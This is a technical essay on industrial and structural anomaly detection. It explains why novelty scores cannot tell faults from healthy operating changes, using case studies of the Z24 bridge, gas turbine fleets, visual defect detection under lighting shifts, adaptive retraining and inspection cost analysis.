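When a detector flags a pump at 85 percent load, the alert shows that the readings are new, but not why. Suppose the bearing temperature is 87.5 °C at that load. In the earlier cooling example, this is healthy if the cooling system reaches its capacity at 75 percent load, and 15 °C too high if it does not. The reading is equally far from the training data in both cases, so a score based on that distance is the same for a healthy bearing and a failing one.

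### The odds of a fault

Bayes' rule shows what information is missing. Let $F$ stand for a fault, $H$ for a healthy change, and $x$ for a novel reading that one of the two has caused. Then

$$\frac{P(F\mid x)}{P(H\mid x)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(H)}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid F)}{p(x\mid H)}.$$

The left side is the odds that a fault caused the reading, which is what the operator wants to know. The factor $P(F)/P(H)$ is the prior odds, or how often faults occur compared with healthy changes. The last factor compares how well each explanation predicts the reading.

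Healthy training data cannot provide either of the two likelihoods in that last factor. They contain no faults from which to estimate $p(x\mid F)$, and no examples of the new healthy condition, because a healthy change is by definition absent from the training data. The monitor learns the density of familiar healthy readings, which does not appear in the formula. A better estimate of that density helps to decide whether $x$ is novel but does not change the odds of a fault.

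Data from several healthy regimes offer a hint about $p(x\mid H)$ because they show how far the readings moved when someone changed a setting. But an engineer who relies on them has to assume that the next change will resemble the earlier ones.

An invented example shows how much the prior odds matter. A pump enters 20 new healthy regimes a year, because of new products, hot weeks and replaced parts, and develops one fault every two years. The monitor flags all of these events. Over two years it flags 40 healthy changes and one fault, so 1 in 41 novelty alarms, or about 2.4 percent, is a fault. A reading would have to be 40 times as probable under a fault as under a healthy change to make a fault as likely as not, and 360 times as probable to make it 90 percent certain.

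The odds that an unusual event is a fault differ from one system to another. In the satellite benchmark described earlier, anomalies made up about 18 percent of the unusual events that engineers marked. Few operators have a count like that for their own machines.

Information from outside the sensor data can greatly change the probability that a novelty is a fault, which no amount of further training on healthy readings would do. Suppose a work log records a change shortly before 95 percent of the pump's new healthy regimes and, by coincidence, before 5 percent of its faults. A novelty with no log entry is then 19 times as probable under a fault, which raises the chance of a fault from 2.4 to 32 percent. For a novelty with an entry, the chance falls to about 1 in 760.

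### What moving the threshold does

An operator who receives too many alarms can raise the threshold. If faults and healthy changes produce the same spread of scores, this removes the same share of both. For the invented pump:

| Share of novelties above the threshold | False alarms | Missed faults | Share of alarms that are faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 a year | None | 2.4% |
| 50% | 10 a year | One every 4 years | 2.4% |
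| 10% | 2 a year | One every 2.2 years | 2.4% |

Raising the novelty threshold makes alarms rarer, but each alarm is no more likely to indicate a fault unless faults tend to score higher than healthy changes. Even then, the higher threshold misses more faults. The operator can choose among combinations of false alarms and missed faults by changing the threshold, but the score determines which combinations are available. Better combinations require a score that uses some information separating faults from healthy changes.

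A healthy change can also score higher than a fault if it disturbs the readings more. Raising the threshold then removes the alarm for the fault before the false alarm for the healthy change. Measurements from a bridge in Switzerland show this.

### The Z24 bridge

The Z24 was a concrete road bridge with spans of 14, 30 and 14 metres over the motorway between Bern and Zurich. ISHMII's *Bridge Z24*, a summary by an international society for structural health monitoring, describes its condition as relatively good. Contractors demolished it at the end of 1998 to make way for new railway tracks. Before the demolition, the European research project SIMCES monitored the healthy bridge for almost a year and then damaged it on purpose.

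*Towards extraction of vibration-based damage indicators* (Limongelli, Chatzi and colleagues, 2016) reports that the researchers measured acceleration at sixteen points and took a sequence of 65,536 samples every hour. From these they calculated the bridge's natural frequencies, the rates at which it vibrates when traffic or wind disturbs it. *On switching response surface models* (Worden and Cross, 2018) explains that such frequencies are useful because they depend on stiffness, and a crack that reduces stiffness usually lowers them.

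*Damage detection under temperature conditions using PCA*, by Soo Lon Wah, Chen and colleagues, lists the deliberate damage to the bridge in order. Researchers lowered one pier by 20 mm, then 40, 80 and 95 mm, and tilted its foundation. After restoring the bridge to a new reference state, they chipped away up to 24 square metres of concrete, simulated a landslide, and made concrete hinges and anchor heads fail. Finally, they cut up to six of sixteen steel tendons.

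Winter had already changed the frequencies before any of this. Plotted against temperature, they follow one line above about 0 °C and a much steeper one below it, where the bridge became stiffer as it got colder. Most engineers attribute the bend to the asphalt, which stiffens in frost, although Worden and Cross note that not everyone agrees. The early conference paper *One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge* names frozen soil as another way temperature could affect the bridge, and neither frozen soil nor stiffer asphalt is a defect.

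Published figures for the size of the temperature effect differ. Gowdridge, Dervilis and Worden (2022), in *On the application of topological data analysis*, put it at about 30 percent, compared with about 7 percent for damage, but show no calculation. Thirty percent looks too high for any single frequency. Soo Lon Wah and colleagues plot the second natural frequency on an axis from 4.8 to 6.0 Hz, which allows a spread of at most 25 percent. Worden and Cross plot the first on an axis from 3.8 to 4.5 Hz, which allows at most about 18 percent. These ranges also include stray readings, so the typical effect of frost is smaller still. Even so, temperature seems to have a larger effect than damage. Limongelli and colleagues also describe temperature as more influential, though they could discern the damage in the second frequency.

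In the first analysis of the data, Peeters and De Roeck (2001) fitted models of frequency against temperature to readings from the healthy bridge and compared new readings with them. If a frequency left the model's limits, they wrote, "there is probably another cause than the temperature", for instance damage. An alarm from their test excludes temperature as the explanation but does not exclude other healthy causes.

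### A monitor trained only on warm months

An operator who installed a monitor on such a bridge in spring might have trained it only on warm weather. Gowdridge and colleagues sorted 3,475 healthy readings from the Z24 bridge by air temperature, with 2,089 above 4 °C, 666 between 0 and 4 °C, and 720 below freezing. Another 457 readings came from the damaged bridge.

A monitor trained on the 2,089 warm readings and sensitive enough to detect a 7 percent change would have sounded repeatedly in the first hard frost, and every alarm would have been false because nobody had yet damaged the bridge. If the operator then raised the threshold until the coldest nights set off no alarms, the monitor would also miss the 7 percent change caused by the damage.

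Frost raises the frequencies and damage usually lowers them, so a monitor that responds only to falling frequencies would not raise an alarm over frost alone. This works as long as frost and damage occur separately, and it relies on knowing how ice and cracks affect stiffness, which can't be learned from the warm readings. If frost raises a frequency by 10 percent while damage lowers it by 7 percent, the frequency is $1.10 \times 0.93 = 1.023$ times its warm value, and the monitor raises no alarm. The Z24 data cannot show how often this would happen, because Soo Lon Wah and colleagues found that every reading from the damaged bridge fell in the warm range.

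A model trained on winter data can still miss damage if it fits that data badly. Worden and Cross trained several models to predict the second frequency from temperature, using 1,000 healthy readings, and tested them on 1,939 later ones, with damage starting at reading 1,205. A single straight line could not follow the bend near freezing, so its 99 percent limits were wide, and the measured frequency stayed within them even as it declined steadily after the damage began. A model with separate lines for separate temperature ranges had much narrower limits and detected the damage soon after it started. A single Gaussian process for all temperatures also detected it, but later.

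All three models had the same data from the same bridge, but they differed in how well they accounted for healthy winter readings, which is the $p(x\mid H)$ term in the odds formula. Soo Lon Wah and colleagues found something similar using 2,000 healthy readings taken above and below freezing, which they split into a cold and a warm group. Their method then correctly classified 99 percent of the remaining healthy readings and 97.2 percent of the damaged ones. The frequencies contained enough information to tell the two apart, but a monitor trained only in warm weather would have failed because it had no healthy winter readings for comparison.

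Gowdridge and colleagues looked for a property that would distinguish damage from temperature more directly. They treated each reading as a point with four coordinates, one for each frequency, and compared the shapes of the resulting clouds. Their method links points over increasing distances and records which clusters and holes persist. The damage cloud differed most from the others, with a total difference, divided by the number of readings, of 0.129, compared with 0.095 for freezing weather, 0.080 for cold and 0.046 for warm.

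That is some evidence that damage has a distinctive effect on the data. But the researchers already knew which cloud showed damage. An operator who met frost for the first time would see a new and unusually shaped cloud, with no damaged one to compare it with. The ranking also depends on the division. Before the division, the damaged cloud differed from the others less than the freezing one did, at 59.1 against 68.1.

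How long a change lasts is another possible clue. Limongelli and colleagues report a model trained on 1,500 readings from the first eight months, with temperatures from several places on the bridge as inputs. Apart from isolated outliers, its error stayed within limits until the damage began, then shifted and did not return. A cold night is unlikely to cause a lasting shift, but a new road surface or a strengthened pier could, because either could change the bridge's frequencies permanently.

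### Healthy causes that nobody had listed

On the Z24, the engineers suspected temperature from the start and measured it in detail. On the Tamar Bridge, a suspension bridge in south-west England, the cause was missing from the model's inputs. Worden and Cross describe a simple model that predicted the bridge's lowest natural frequency from the volume of traffic. The model followed the slow variations well for most of the record but failed completely for a few short periods, and adding temperature as an input did not help.

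The engineers checked their other measurements and found that the failures coincided with strong winds blowing across the deck. The wind had no noticeable effect on the deck's vertical vibration below 25 miles per hour, but above that the vibration grew in proportion to wind speed. Once they added vibration strength to the model, the predictions fitted again. A model that chose its own breakpoints also placed one at 25 miles per hour, but only after somebody had included wind speed among the variables.

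A monitor that used the traffic model's error as its anomaly score would have raised an alarm in those winds. The alarm would have been useful because it would have revealed something about the bridge that its engineers had not suspected. But it would have been a false warning of damage, and the traffic and frequency data alone could not have shown that it was false.

Weather can also affect readings in ways that temperature correction does not remove. Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026), in *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring*, studied a steel railway bridge near Leuven in Belgium. Its natural frequencies rose and fell together more closely in cold, humid weather than in warm, dry weather. The usual correction subtracts the average effect of temperature from each frequency but does not adjust for changes in how the frequencies vary together.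 Many damage scores depend on that relationship, so even after correction a healthy bridge can look abnormal and a damaged one normal. The Leuven record also contains few readings from below freezing, so the estimate of how the frequencies vary together is least certain at those temperatures.

### Cameras under new light

Visual inspection has the same problem when the lighting or camera angle changes. Most research uses MVTec AD, a collection of product photographs with the objects of each type roughly aligned. *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023) introduced AeBAD, a harder collection of aircraft engine blade photographs in which the training and test images differ in viewpoint and lighting.

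In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) tested one detector on four MVTec categories (cables, hazelnuts, metal nuts and wood) and on AeBAD-S, part of the blade collection. The detector uses DINOv2, a network already trained on general photographs, to describe each of an image's 256 patches with 384 numbers. It compares each patch with the most similar patch from the healthy training images and calculates the image's anomaly score from the five largest differences. Its AUROC averaged 0.989 across the MVTec categories and was 0.678 on AeBAD-S.

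If the scores of healthy and defective images followed bell-shaped curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90 percent of the defects would flag about 2.5 percent of the healthy images in the MVTec categories and more than 70 percent of the healthy blades.

Muhamath tried to filter out the effect of the new conditions, on the assumption that a change of lighting affects the whole image in a similar way, while a defect affects a few patches. The filter splits the differences into a broad, repetitive part and a part concentrated in a few patches, and scores only the second.

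| AUROC | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Four MVTec categories | 0.989 | 0.913 |
| AeBAD-S, all defects | 0.678 | 0.729 |
| AeBAD-S, ablation | 0.536 | 0.661 |
| AeBAD-S, breakdown | 0.889 | 0.780 |
| AeBAD-S, fracture | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| AeBAD-S, groove | 0.633 | 0.738 |

The overall gain on the blades is probably real (95 percent interval 0.024 to 0.081). But the filter made the detector worse at finding "breakdown" defects, which it had previously found most reliably, and worse on the MVTec images, which had no shift to remove. According to Muhamath, this is because real defects can also have a broad, repetitive pattern. In pictures of bottles, defects caused differences at least as repetitive as those caused by artificial noise. Glare, by contrast, can be confined to one small spot.

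The bottles also show how a shift affects a fixed threshold. Muhamath set the threshold so that 5 percent of healthy bottles caused an alarm. After he added noise to the images, every healthy bottle caused one. The filter brought the rate back to 5 percent, a better result than on the other MVTec categories, but Muhamath had used the bottles to choose the filter's settings.

Blades and hazelnuts differ in many ways besides lighting and viewpoint, including the kinds of defect, so the drop from 0.989 to 0.678 does not isolate the effect of lighting and viewpoint. *Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison using RobustAD, a collection of photographs of metal parts, circuit boards and piled bags. Each kind of object appears in one original set-up and in five or six others with different conditions, so a detector can be tested on the same kind of object with and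 without a shift.

The tests used simple detectors built on four pretrained networks. Depending on the network, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in nine to eleven of the sixteen changed set-ups. The average drop in those set-ups was between 0.20 and 0.45.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether the networks could no longer pick up the defects or the detectors were comparing new images with outdated healthy examples. They rebuilt each detector's reference set with sixteen healthy images from the new set-up and changed nothing else. This typically recovered 93 to 99 percent of the lost performance. As a control, they added sixteen images to the original reference set, so a larger set cannot explain the recovery.

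In the odds formula, those sixteen images are a sample from $p(x\mid H)$. Someone had to confirm that they showed healthy objects, because the detector could not. The researchers also proved a limit to this result. A change that alters every image in the same reversible way, such as a permanently dimmer lamp, destroys no information about defects, but information can be lost when the disturbance varies from image to image and resembles the effect of a defect, as moving reflections might on a scratched metal surface.

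Without any images from the new set-up, a designer has to guess what healthy change will look like. Cao and colleagues altered the brightness, contrast and background of their training images and noted which features responded. Their detector limits the influence of those features when they deviate across most of an image. This raised its AUROC from 0.841 to 0.876 on AeBAD-S and from 0.830 to 0.854 on RobustAD, and it still reached 0.992 on MVTec AD. The method corrects only for the kinds of change its designers simulated, which do not include a new viewpoint.

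*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) repeats a warning from RobustAD's creators that robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones. A change of conditions can also hide a defect. If a scratch no longer shows under a new lamp, adjusting the novelty score or the threshold will not help detect it. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) presents 999 objects, each photographed in 120 combinations of viewpoint and lighting, and argues that whether a defect is detectable depends on the combination.

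### Reporting "outside the training range" separately

Novelty alone cannot identify the cause, but a monitor can avoid reporting every novelty as a fault. It can first check whether the operating conditions, such as load, speed and temperature, are within its training range. If they are, it compares the sensor readings with what those conditions should produce and reports either "healthy" or "suspected fault". If they are not, it reports "outside the training range" and does not assess health. Martínez Heras and Donati took much the same approach for their spacecraft.

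The best models of the Z24 bridge came close to indicating when they were outside their training range, without a separate message. Worden and Cross noticed that the limits of their multi-line model widened abruptly at a few points before the damage, when temperatures were slightly higher than any in the training data. If a monitoring system had treated such widening as "outside the training range", it would have given no verdict for those hours. In a summer much hotter than the recorded ones, there would be no verdict for weeks.

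This is an improvement because the operator no longer mistakes a warm day for a cracked pier. But the operator must still work out whether a change is a fault, which the monitor was supposed to do. If each of the hypothetical pump's 20 new regimes lasts a week before someone checks and accepts it, the monitor cannot classify the pump as healthy or faulty on 140 days of the year. If faults start at a constant rate, 38 percent of them start in those weeks. The true share could be higher, since an unusually heavy load is a plausible cause of a fault.

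For each message, someone must decide whether to stop the machine, inspect it or let it run, using costs and a fault probability that the monitor doesn't provide. If the probability is the 2.4 percent calculated above and an inspection reliably finds any fault, inspecting is worthwhile when an undetected fault would cost more than 41 times as much as the inspection. That may be true for a bridge but not for a small pump with a spare beside it.

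Someone also has to decide where the training range ends. The railway bridge near Leuven had only a few readings from below freezing. A strict rule would treat frost as outside the range and give no judgement on the bridge in cold weather, while a lenient rule would include frost and rely on a model that has little data there.

A monitor can separate a fault from healthy change only if it measures the operating conditions that affect its readings. On the Tamar Bridge, the wind was unusual during ordinary traffic. A monitor that measured traffic as its only operating condition would have classed those readings as inside the training range and reported a suspected fault.

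Mistaking a fault for a healthy change is more dangerous than the reverse. When a seal leaks, the pressure behind a pump may fall, and an automatic controller may respond by speeding the pump up. If the new speed is above any in the training data, the monitor displays "outside the training range", although a fault caused the change. The operator may already have received twenty such messages that year, all of them harmless, and so have little reason to check the seal.

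## Can more data or continuous adaptation close the gap?

If a monitor keeps flagging data as outside its training range, the operator can widen that range by recording healthy data for longer, borrowing data from similar machines, or continually retraining the model while the machine runs. Each option brings new conditions into the training range, but someone has to decide, or assume, that the added data are healthy. Michau and Fink compared the three options on a fleet of gas turbines.

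### A year of data from 112 gas turbines

The fleet had 112 turbines of similar design that ran in different environments. A stator vane failed in 12 of them during the year of recording. Stator vanes are blades that redirect the gas between a compressor's blade rows. Experts identified no fault in the other 100 turbines. Each turbine provided 24 variables every five minutes: 15 sensor measurements and nine quantities, such as efficiency, that a physical model had converted to standard conditions of 15 °C and one atmosphere.

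Michau and Fink tested their monitors on the 12 turbines that failed. An alarm counted as false if it came more than a month before the experts detected the fault. The researchers ignored the month just before detection because the turbine might already have been deteriorating. They counted the fault as caught if at least one reading after the experts detected it crossed the threshold. A model was valid if it caught the fault and raised false alarms on less than 15 percent of healthy readings.

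These criteria are lenient. At one reading every five minutes, a false-alarm rate of 15 percent means 43 false alarms a day. Each turbine also supplied only 10 to 1,000 readings after its fault was discovered. A monitor that raised an alarm at random on 4 percent of readings would "catch" a fault 34 percent of the time if the turbine supplied ten readings, and almost always if it supplied 1,000. The number of valid models therefore mainly reflects how well the monitors avoided false alarms.

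| Training data | Valid models out of 12 | Average false-alarm rate of the valid models |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | 4 | 4.1% |
| First nine months | 8 | 3.1% |
| First two months, with retraining every fortnight | 7 | 0.0% |
| Two months plus a year from another turbine, chosen by anomaly score | 6 | 6.4% |
| Two months plus a year from another turbine, chosen by statistical distance | 7 | 5.3% |
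| Two months plus a year from another turbine, with aligned features | 10 | 4.8% |

The last two counts each include one turbine slightly over the limit, with false-alarm rates of 15.4 and 15.3 percent respectively. Without these turbines, the counts are six and nine.

Training on nine months of data doubled the number of valid models, but four turbines still failed the test. The monitor missed the fault on one and raised false alarms on 42, 96 and 100 percent of healthy readings on the other three, so even nine months of data had not covered the conditions that followed.

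Michau and Fink give no separate test period for the nine-month model, but they probably tested it only on the months after its training. The general test period began in the third month, so about seven of its nine months were also training months for this model, and using it would have made the model look better than it was. The threshold was 1.2 times the 99.5th percentile of healthy scores, which keeps false alarms on familiar data below 0.5 percent. With readings spread evenly over the year, a test on seven familiar months and two new ones could therefore produce at most about 22 percent false alarms, well below the three rates above. If the model was tested only on the later months, it had about two months in which to meet new conditions, while the other models had nine, so part of its advantage may come from the shorter test.

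Retraining every fortnight worked either very well or very badly. The researchers first trained the monitor on two months of data, then ran it on the next two weeks. If the share of alarms in those weeks was below a set limit, they added the new data to the training set and retrained the monitor. Otherwise they discarded the new data. Seven turbines ended with almost no false alarms, but four had false-alarm rates between 73 and 90 percent. Retraining had raised the rate on three of those four, in one case from 36 to 83 percent.

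The update rule may explain this. When a turbine moves to a new load, most readings may set off alarms, so the rule discards the fortnight. The next fortnight at that load then looks just as unfamiliar, so the rule discards it too. A higher limit would let in data from the new load, but also more faulty data. Michau and Fink tried several limits and reported the best results. They found a clear improvement over the two-month model only with limits above 15 percent, which they considered too high for real use. An operator with no recorded faults could not have compared the limits in this way.

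### Borrowing data from another turbine

When a turbine has run for only two months, another turbine in the fleet may already have been through summer, winter and full load. Michau and Fink tried two methods of choosing a partner from the 100 healthy turbines. In the first, they trained a monitor on the new turbine's two months of data, ran it on each candidate, and picked the one with the lowest average anomaly score. In the second, they picked the partner by maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical measure of how much two sets of readings differ. With either method, they then trained a monitor on the new turbine's two months of data plus the partner's whole year.

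Adding training data from another turbine can make a monitor miss a fault. On one turbine, a model trained on two months of the turbine's own data caught the fault with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent. After the researchers added data from the statistically closest partner turbine, the model missed it. The same happened on three other turbines, but their two-month models had raised too many false alarms to be useful. A reading that is healthy on one turbine can be a sign of damage on another, for example if the two run at different temperatures.

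Feature alignment is meant to remove such differences before the data are combined. A network, the encoder, converts each set of 24 readings into ten numbers called features. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to identify which turbine the features came from. Training adjusts the encoder so that the discriminator fails. If one turbine stands at a warmer site, for instance, the encoder can shift its readings until they overlap with the other turbine's.

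The encoder could also defeat the discriminator by giving every reading the same features, which would erase faults as well. Michau and Fink therefore added a penalty for changing the relative distances between readings:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \sum_{S}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\Big|\,\lVert X_i-X_j\rVert-\eta\,\lVert F_i-F_j\rVert\,\Big|.$$

Here $S$ stands for each turbine's data in turn, $X_i$ is a reading, $F_i$ its features, and $\eta$ a common scale factor. If two readings from one turbine are far apart, their features must be too. The encoder minimises $\mathcal{L}_F - \alpha\mathcal{L}_D$, where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the discriminator's error and $\alpha$ sets its weight. A one-class classifier then learns from the features of both turbines.

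Alignment gave ten valid models, the best result in the study, but it can also do harm. On the turbine whose fault disappeared after borrowing, 99 of the 100 possible partners gave a valid model without alignment, and only 33 did with it. Alignment treats every systematic difference between two turbines as harmless, even though a difference could also come from unnoticed damage.

With the right partner, alignment would have worked on all 12 turbines, with at most 1.3 percent false alarms. But Michau and Fink could identify those partners only afterwards, from the test results. On average, 55 of the 100 partners gave a valid model, so choosing partners at random would succeed on six or seven turbines. They chose the partner with the lowest final training loss. This worked better than random choice, but the loss had a correlation of only 0.2 with the false-alarm rate, compared with 0.3 for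 the statistical distance and 0.45 for the anomaly score.

A good partner has already operated in the conditions that the new turbine will encounter later, and its healthy readings do not resemble the new turbine's future fault. The first two months of healthy data contain neither those conditions nor that fault, so a similarity measure based on them can easily pick the wrong partner.

*A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines* (Hendrickx, Meert and colleagues, 2019) avoids the need for historical data by comparing machines with each other at the same moment. The method groups machines that behave alike and treats those outside the majority as suspicious. If a whole conveyor belt speeds up, all its motors change together and none stands out, even if the belt has never run so fast before. The other motors provide a sample of healthy behaviour under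 the new condition, which healthy training data lack.

The method assumes that most of the machines are healthy and that all run under similar conditions in similar surroundings. These assumptions suit the motors of one train better than gas turbines in different climates. A defect that affects most of the fleet at once, such as a bad batch of bearings, would make the few healthy machines look faulty.

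### How retraining can absorb a fault

Continuous retraining has a more serious weakness than the discarded fortnights on the gas turbines. Suppose a worn bearing warms by 1 °C every fortnight, and the monitor sounds an alarm when the temperature is more than 3 °C above normal. If the normal value is fixed, the alarm sounds in the fourth fortnight. If the normal value is instead the average of the previous four fortnights, it rises along with the bearing's temperature, and the alarm never sounds as long as the warming continues at this rate.

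| Fortnight | Rise since the fault began | Average rise over the previous four fortnights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 °C | 0 °C | 1 °C |
| 2 | 2 °C | 0.25 °C | 1.75 °C |
| 3 | 3 °C | 0.75 °C | 2.25 °C |
| 4 | 4 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 5 | 5 °C | 2.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 26 | 26 °C | 23.5 °C | 2.5 °C |

The difference never exceeds 2.5 °C. After a year the bearing is 26 °C too hot, and the monitor has not raised an alarm. In general, if the temperature rises by $g$ per fortnight and the average covers $k$ fortnights, the difference settles at $g(k+1)/2$. A monitor that uses an average of any fixed length will therefore miss a fault that develops slowly enough.

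Keeping the old data does not necessarily help. If a distance-based monitor adds each fortnight of data it accepts to its training set, the next fortnight's temperature is only 1 °C from the newest addition, so the accepted region grows along with the fault.

As a safeguard, many adaptive monitors learn only from data that look normal. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) describes one that skips an update whenever it classifies the new reading as a fault. This keeps a sudden failure out of the training data, but not the bearing's readings, which all pass the test. The same safeguard can exclude a sudden healthy change, as the fortnightly rule probably did on the gas turbines.

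Another safeguard is to compare new readings with an older version of the model. According to *Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA*, this makes slow drifts easier to detect. In the bearing example, if the four-fortnight average ends one fortnight earlier, the difference reaches 3.25 °C in the fourth fortnight and sets off the alarm. But a bearing that warmed by 0.8 °C a fortnight would still go undetected, because the difference would never exceed 2.8 °C.

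The delay also prolongs false alarms. If a harmless change permanently raises the temperature by 5 °C, the ordinary four-fortnight average causes alarms for two fortnights and the delayed average for three. An operator can also leave the original fixed monitor running beside the adaptive one. The fixed monitor will detect the drift, but after the harmless change it will keep raising alarms until someone resets it.

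*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends a separate detector for abrupt changes. When this detector finds that the system has entered a new regime, the monitor pauses anomaly detection, retrains on data from the "new normal" and then resumes. The paper adds that operators who track the process settings directly can schedule the retraining in advance. A scheduled change has a known cause, but a change detected from sensor data alone may be the result of a fault. Retraining would then make the monitor treat the faulty state as normal.

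### Adapting to the operating conditions alone

Sun and Fink designed TARD (test-time domain adaptation for robust fault detection) to keep a model from learning to treat faults as normal while it adapts. "Test-time" means the model keeps adapting while in use. TARD uses the separation described earlier between operating conditions, here called control variables $w$, and sensor measurements $x$. It adapts to changes in $w$ but not to changes in $x$.

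The method starts with an autoencoder $f$, trained on plentiful healthy data from one machine or period. The autoencoder receives both kinds of variable but rebuilds only the measurements, so a new setting does not directly add to the anomaly score. The engineers then freeze it and train a small second network $h$ on a limited amount of healthy data from the new machine or period. This network receives only the control variables and learns to correct the autoencoder's errors. The combined estimate is

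$$\hat{x} = f(x,w) + h(w).$$

During operation, the weights of both networks stay fixed, but one layer in $h$ keeps adjusting to the control variables. For each new batch of data, this layer updates the mean and spread it uses to rescale its inputs. The monitor then scores the errors as in the pump study described at the beginning.

An older method, adaptive batch normalisation, rescales the measurements as well. Suppose a healthy bearing runs at about 60 °C, and a fault keeps it at about 70 °C for an entire batch. Subtracting the batch average leaves values around zero, as it would for a healthy bearing, which hides the fault. TARD avoids this because its adapting layer never receives the bearing temperature.

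The rescaling may still remove useful information about the operating conditions. If the layer uses only the current batch, steady loads of 85 and 55 percent both end up near zero, and $h$ adds roughly the same correction to each. The autoencoder must then account for the difference, although it may never have been trained at 85 percent.

Sun and Fink tested TARD on two facilities that pump mixtures of fluids through pipes. At Cranfield University, researchers had deliberately introduced six kinds of fault, most of them gradually. TARD learned from three healthy recordings, then used 2,500 healthy samples to adapt to each kind of fault recording. The second data set, PRONTO, has 20 operating conditions and three kinds of fault. TARD learned from 3,000 healthy samples in PRONTO and adapted with 500. The table gives the AUROC and the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real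 with the share of faulty readings that cause an alarm. An F1 score of 1 is perfect.

| Fault | AUROC without adaptation | AUROC with TARD | F1 without adaptation | F1 with TARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranfield: air line blockage | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Cranfield: water line blockage | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Cranfield: blocked separator input | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Cranfield: open bypass | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
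| Cranfield: slugging (irregular flow) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Cranfield: pressurised 2-inch line | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| PRONTO: air leakage | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| PRONTO: air blockage | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| PRONTO: diverted flow | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The F1 scores make the gains at Cranfield look larger than they are. The air line was blocked for 67 percent of the recorded time, according to the reported start and end times. A monitor that sounded continuously would catch every faulty reading, and 67 percent of its alarms would be correct. Its F1 score would be 0.80, higher than TARD's 0.70. It would also outscore TARD on the blocked separator (0.91 against 0.79) and the open bypass (0.85 against 0.69).

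The AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how much of the recording is faulty. By that measure, TARD did not improve detection of the blocked air line and barely improved detection of the open bypass, but it clearly helped with the separator and two of the PRONTO faults. Adaptive batch normalisation lowered the F1 score for air leakage from 0.62 to 0.36, which fits the concern that adapting to the measurements hides faults.

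TARD depends on the assumption that a change in the control variables does not indicate a fault. The Cranfield data put this in doubt, because the two control variables are the measured inflows of air and water, and two of the faults are blockages of the air and water lines. A blocked line can reduce the measured inflow, and TARD would then treat the reduction as a new operating condition and adapt to it.

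The results leave the doubt unresolved. TARD gained little on the two blockages, as one would expect if it absorbed part of the fault. But it also gained little on the open bypass, and it improved a lot on PRONTO's air leakage, even though measured air inflow is a control variable there too. A direct test would run the same monitor twice, once with the measured inflow as the control variable and once with the inflow the operator had requested, because a blockage can change the measured inflow without changing the requested one.

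Even a requested value is not always safe to adapt to. Sun and Fink count settings chosen by an automatic controller as control variables, so in the earlier example of a controller that speeds up a pump with a leaking seal, TARD would adapt to the higher speed.

An earlier version of the method shows what adaptation can achieve when faults show up mostly in measurements other than the control variables. In the pump study, Sun, Fink and colleagues trained it on one pump and adapted it to the other four. The control variables were flow, speed, pressures, head (the pressure a pump adds, expressed as a height of liquid) and shaft power. The reported faults were all in seals, which had their own pressure, temperature and level sensors. A worn impeller would have been a harder test, because it can change the flow and head directly.

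The adaptive monitor raised an alarm within the two weeks before each of the seven reported seal faults, while the same model without adaptation did so for only three. One fault occurred 19 months after the adaptation training, and the warning came nine days ahead. Adaptation cut the false-alarm rate from 15 to 2 percent on one pump but raised it from zero to 7 percent on another. That second pump had two of the seven faults, and at that false-alarm rate, an alarm in the two weeks before a fault could be coincidence.

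### When an inspection is worth its cost

In the bearing example, a single inspection by an engineer before the fourth update could have stopped the monitor from learning the fault, because the operator would have known not to accept the new temperature as normal. But inspecting a machine before every update is expensive. Active learning methods choose which data a person should label, and in condition monitoring, labeling usually requires inspecting the machine.

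Hughes, Bull and colleagues (2022), in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, inspect a structure whenever the expected benefit of knowing its condition exceeds the cost of finding out. For a machine that is either healthy or faulty, the calculation is short. Let $p$ be the probability of a fault, $R$ the cost of a repair and $M$ the cost of leaving a fault alone. Without an inspection, the operator picks the cheaper of repairing now, at cost $R$, and waiting, at an expected cost of $pM$. A perfectly reliable inspection means paying for the repair only if there is a fault, at an expected cost of $pR$. The most an operator should pay for it is therefore

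$$\min(R,\;pM) - pR.$$

Suppose a repair costs €20,000, a neglected fault €500,000 and an inspection €5,000. At the 2.4 percent fault probability of the pump example, the inspection is worth €11,520, so the operator should order it. At 0.1 percent it is worth only €480. At 90 percent it is worth €2,000, and the operator should repair the machine without inspecting it. With these costs, an inspection is worth its price if the fault probability is between about 1 and 75 percent.

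Hughes and colleagues tested the rule on recorded data from the Z24 bridge, with invented costs. The classifier began with labels for about six readings and could request more as the data arrived. At first, inspections chosen by the rule improved its maintenance decisions faster than the same number of random ones. Later the decisions slowly got worse. Because the rule mostly selects uncertain cases, the labelled data no longer reflected how often each condition occurs. The classifier modelled each condition as a normal distribution and learned the wrong proportions from these labels. A classifier that learned only the boundaries between conditions did not deteriorate and needed fewer inspections.

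Poole, Dervilis and colleagues (2025), in *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring*, combined inspections with data from other structures. They built three laboratory bridges with 3-metre decks and different support positions, and cooled two of them below freezing. When a wet fabric sheet on the deck froze, it stiffened the deck, much as frost stiffens a real bridge. To imitate damage, they attached masses of 21.6 or 64.4 grams to the 30-kilogram deck.

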